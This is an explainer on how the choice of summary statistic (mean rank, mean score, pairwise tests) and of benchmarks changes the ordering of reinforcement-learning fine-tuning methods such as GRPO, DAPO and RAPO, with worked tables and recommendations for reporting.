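GRPO scores higher than DAPO on six of the ten benchmarks. If the table contained only these two methods, GRPO would therefore lead, with a mean rank of 1.40 to DAPO's 1.60. Adding rows changes the order twice:

| Methods in the table | GRPO | DAPO | Better mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and DAPO | 1.40 | 1.60 | GRPO |
| With Tree-GRPO and ARPO | 3.10 | 2.95 | DAPO |
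| All eight RL methods | 5.70 | 5.95 | GRPO |
| With the six other baselines | 6.65 | 7.45 | GRPO |

The reason is that a mean rank adds up a method's results against every other method in the table. GRPO loses to Tree-GRPO on nine benchmarks, DAPO on only six. ARPO also beats GRPO slightly more often than it beats DAPO. These extra defeats outweigh GRPO's 6–4 record against DAPO. More precisely, if a tie counts as half a win,

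mean rank = m − (m − 1) × mean win rate

where the mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other methods that a method wins. ARPO wins 70% of its comparisons in the four-method table, and 4 − 3 × 0.70 = 1.90.

With all eight RL methods, the three summaries are:

| Method | Mean score | Mean rank | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 51.3 | 1.50 | 7 |
| AEPO | 49.6 | 3.60 | ⅓ |
| ARPO | 49.3 | 3.80 | ⅓ |
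| Tree-GRPO | 49.1 | 4.50 | ⅓ |
| GPPO | 47.9 | 5.20 | 0 |
| GiGPO | 47.4 | 5.75 | 0 |
| GRPO | 46.7 | 5.70 | 1 |
| DAPO | 45.1 | 5.95 | 1 |

RAPO is first by mean score, mean rank and number of wins. Mean score and mean rank put the methods in the same order except for GiGPO and GRPO. DAPO is last by both of these measures but shares second place by number of wins.

Researchers can use this dependence on the other rows to favor their own method, even unintentionally. Benavoli and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with pointing out that listing weaker versions of a new method improves its mean rank relative to its rivals. Suppose we take the table with only GRPO and DAPO and add a version of DAPO that scores half a point less on every benchmark. On the six benchmarks where GRPO wins, DAPO still has rank 2. On the other four, the weaker version comes between the two and pushes GRPO down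 to rank 3. The mean ranks are now 1.60 for DAPO and 1.80 for GRPO, so DAPO leads although neither method's scores have changed. A paper also adds weaker versions of its method when it includes ablations (versions with a component removed) in the ranking.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues demonstrate the effect with published results for time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one weak classifier in the comparison with another reversed the order of two stronger ones, DrCIF and InceptionTime, and changed the difference between them from non-significant to significant.

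### The Nemenyi test

The standard procedure for mean ranks has two steps. The Friedman test first checks whether the methods differ at all. If Rⱼ is the sum of method j's ranks, its statistic is

S = 12 / (K m (m + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − K(m + 1)/2)²

In the four-method table, the rank sums are 31, 29.5, 20.5 and 19. If the methods were equal, each would be 25 on average. This gives S = 6.75 (p = 0.08), below the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5% level, so a strict analysis would stop there.

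If the Friedman test is significant, the Nemenyi test compares the methods in pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

critical difference = q × √(m(m + 1) / (6K))

where q allows for the number of pairs. For four methods q is 2.57, so with ten benchmarks the critical difference is 2.57 × √(20/60) = 1.48. The largest gap in the table, between ARPO and GRPO, is 1.20, so no pair differs significantly.

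The test assumes that the benchmarks are independent, but the ten columns here are not. MATH500 consists of problems from MATH, and the two AIME sets come from the same competition. Counting the same kind of problem twice can determine which method ranks higher. If either MATH500 or MATH is left out, GRPO again has a better mean rank than DAPO (3.00 against 3.17 or 3.11).

Even benchmarks with unrelated questions share the checkpoint, so the test can count one lucky training run up to ten times.

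### Tests that use only two methods

Benavoli and colleagues argue against the Nemenyi test and similar tests because whether two methods differ significantly can depend on which other methods are included. In one of their examples, algorithms A and B each win by 30 points on ten of twenty datasets. A test of A and B alone finds no difference (p = 1), but adding three other algorithms to the comparison makes the difference between A and B significant.

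The test based on mean ranks can also miss a real difference. In a simulation with twenty datasets, B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other algorithms were far better than both. The sign test, which uses only the wins and losses between A and B, detected the difference 94% of the time. The mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time, because the critical difference grows with the number of algorithms while the gap between A and B stays the same.

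They recommend either the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The Wilcoxon test numbers the K differences between two methods from smallest to largest in absolute size, starting at 1, and adds up the numbers for each method's wins. A method that loses only by small amounts gets a lower p-value than one that loses equally often by large amounts. The test is more powerful than the sign test but assumes symmetrically distributed differences. It also loses part of the advantage of ranks, because it compares the size of gaps on different benchmarks, such as AIME and GSM8K.

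RAPO beats each of the other seven RL methods on nine or ten of the ten benchmarks, so one might expect the tests to agree about it. They don't:

| Test at the 5% level | Methods that RAPO beats significantly |
|---|---|
| Nemenyi (critical difference 3.32) | GPPO, GiGPO, GRPO, DAPO |
| Sign test with Holm's correction | GPPO, GiGPO |
| Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction | all seven |

GRPO and AEPO both lose to RAPO on nine benchmarks, but only GRPO is significantly worse under the Nemenyi test, because it also loses to most of the other methods. The Wilcoxon test is the most favourable to RAPO because most of RAPO's losses are small. For instance, RAPO loses to AEPO only on AIME25, by 0.6 points, and the Wilcoxon test for that pair gives p = 0.006. All three tests assume that the ten benchmarks are independent.

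The results of pairwise tests still depend partly on the other methods being compared. Under Holm's correction, the threshold for one pair depends on the other pairs' p-values, so replacing one method can change whether the difference between two others is significant. This is how the difference between DrCIF and InceptionTime became significant, since the p-value for that pair was the same in both comparisons.

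Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore propose to put the pairwise results themselves at the centre of the report, and to order the methods by a measure that other rows can't affect. For the four methods, such a summary could look like this, with each cell giving the row method's mean lead in points and its wins, ties and losses:

| | Tree-GRPO | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | +0.25 (5–1–4) | +2.63 (8–0–2) | +4.20 (7–1–2) |
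| Tree-GRPO | | +2.38 (9–0–1) | +3.95 (6–0–4) |
| GRPO | | | +1.57 (6–0–4) |

Adding a fifth method would add a row or column but leave these six cells unchanged.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better formula for combining ranks can't solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this around 1950 for elections, and the result carries over if benchmarks are the voters and methods are the candidates. With at least three methods and two benchmarks, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

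- The result is a consistent order of all the methods.
- If every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark ranks A against B.

Mean rank violates the last condition, as the comparison of GRPO and DAPO showed. Pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A wins on more benchmarks, satisfies that condition but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

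Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to machine learning. They distinguish ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine scores. The theorem covers only ordinal benchmarks. Two methods' mean scores depend only on their own results, so adding another method can't reverse their order. But using the mean assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark, and changing the metric on one benchmark can change the order. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking.

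The theorem concerns every possible set of rankings, and real ones may cause fewer problems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for conditions under which pairwise majority gives a consistent order. Their voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and answer length, which ranked language models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. One such condition is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks them lower the further they are from its top-ranked point. Pairwise majority was consistent in every case with three accuracy metrics, and in 81% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Average ranks were less stable. On 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others in at least one case.

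Tables of RL results probably resemble the all-accuracy case more closely, although benchmarks can disagree more than three versions of accuracy do. Cycles are easy to check for, and pairwise majority produces none among the eight RL methods in the running example. It ranks RAPO first, followed by AEPO, ARPO and Tree-GRPO, with DAPO last.

### Ranks are harder to inflate from a few benchmarks

Mean ranks have one advantage that the criticism so far leaves out. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that the model would then score 100% on those tasks and that its other scores would stay the same. The table gives the median over all the models on each leaderboard:

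| Summary | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A perfect score on a hard task can raise a model's mean score a lot, but in a ranking it counts no more than a narrow first place. Mean win rate gives the same order as mean rank when there are no ties, so the result applies to both. The result matters even when nobody is manipulating the comparison, because a benchmark that leaked into a model's training data would have a similar effect. But the study holds the set of models fixed, so it doesn't cover manipulation by adding weak variants, and mean ranks are vulnerable to that.

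HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, first combined results using mean win rate because its tests use different metrics. In 2025, its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, because win rates depend on which models are listed and can change when scores change slightly.

The mean score is the better main summary for a typical table of RL methods if all columns are percentages of correct answers. Such a table has few rows, and a reader may well want to compare two of its methods with a third from elsewhere. Ranks are more useful for checking whether one column produces the lead, or when the metrics have no common unit.

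### The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the formula

Liang and colleagues re-scored nine of their configurations in several ways. These were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds each, separately from the twelve-seed experiment. The table shows how closely the order under other summaries matches the order under their main one (Spearman correlation), and how far apart the best and worst configurations are:

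| Summary | Correlation with the main summary | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main summary, 12 benchmarks, equal weight per subject | 1.00 | 3.31 |
| Same 12, equal weight per benchmark | 0.88 | 2.79 |
| Same 12, equal weight per question | 0.88 | 2.17 |
| Five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA | −0.33 | 0.90 |

Changing the weights made little difference, but leaving out logic and most of science changed the winners. The six-benchmark summary puts `topk` and `diffband` first, while the main summary puts `gfpo` and `difffilter` first. This is partly because methods that do better in one subject can do worse in another. For example, `diffband` has the highest average in logic and the lowest in science.

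The correlation of −0.33 is compatible with no relationship, because with only nine configurations it would need to be beyond about ±0.70 to be significant at the 5% level. The nine are also within 0.9 points of each other on the six-benchmark summary, so noise probably decides much of their order there. It is safer to conclude that the order on mathematics gave no useful information about the order on the full set than that methods which are good at mathematics are bad overall. Anyone who had published only the mathematics results would have named a winner that the other benchmarks don't support.

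### What to report

A paper should report the score, metric and number of questions for every benchmark, even if it also gives an average, because an average can hide an error in one benchmark's scores. In an earlier version of Liang and colleagues' Llama results, the evaluation program scored unsupported mathematics tasks as zero without warning, which produced overall scores of 14 to 16. After the correction, plain GRPO scored 21.1.

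Researchers should choose the summary, the benchmarks and their weights before they see any results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) shows how much freedom researchers have if they don't. It re-analysed a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets in 288 defensible ways, varying the subset of datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the summary (mean, median, mean rank or number of wins). Eight methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second in at least one. Ten came last or tied for last in at least one. For most methods, one or two favourable choices were enough to reach or nearly reach their best possible rank. The performance measure and the datasets usually mattered more than the summary,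 as in Liang and colleagues' re-scoring.

The summary also needs an interval. If the researchers repeated the training, they should calculate the summary separately for each seed and then take the interval over seeds, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. This automatically accounts for seeds that are lucky on several benchmarks at once. With a single run, they can at least combine the standard errors from the questions:

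standard error of the mean gap = √(SE₁² + … + SE_K²) / K

where SEₖ is the standard error of the gap on benchmark k and the errors are independent. A small benchmark contributes a lot of noise to a mean that weights all benchmarks equally. In the running example, each AIME set has a standard error of about 8.4 points for the gap between two methods with one attempt per question. These 60 questions alone give the ten-benchmark gap a standard error of 1.2 points, which is most of RAPO's 1.75-point lead over AEPO.

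Finally, a leave-one-out check recalculates the summary with each benchmark removed in turn. The table shows the result for four leads in mean score, together with the spread, which is the standard deviation of the lead over the ten benchmarks:

| Lead | Points | Spread | Benchmarks where it reverses | Lead without the most favourable benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO over GRPO | 4.61 | 3.80 | 1 | 3.80 |
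| RAPO over AEPO | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1 | 1.37 |
| GRPO over DAPO | 1.57 | 6.00 | 4 | 0.09 |
| ARPO over Tree-GRPO | 0.25 | 1.59 | 4 | −0.03 |

RAPO leads AEPO by about as much as GRPO leads DAPO, but RAPO's lead doesn't depend on any one benchmark. Removing 2Wiki almost eliminates GRPO's lead, and removing Bamboogle puts Tree-GRPO ahead of ARPO.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, suggest comparing a lead with its spread, measured as a standard deviation. They tested programs that find the cause of failures in online services on three benchmarks, each combining three or four systems. Of 15 leads larger than their spread, 14 held on every system, while 6 of the 8 smaller ones reversed on at least one. The rule is less reliable for a table with ten columns. Among three values, the lowest can't be more than 1.15 standard deviations below the mean, so a lead larger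 than its spread can hardly reverse on any of them. Among ten values, the lowest can be 2.85 standard deviations below the mean. Both of RAPO's leads exceed their spread yet reverse on one benchmark.
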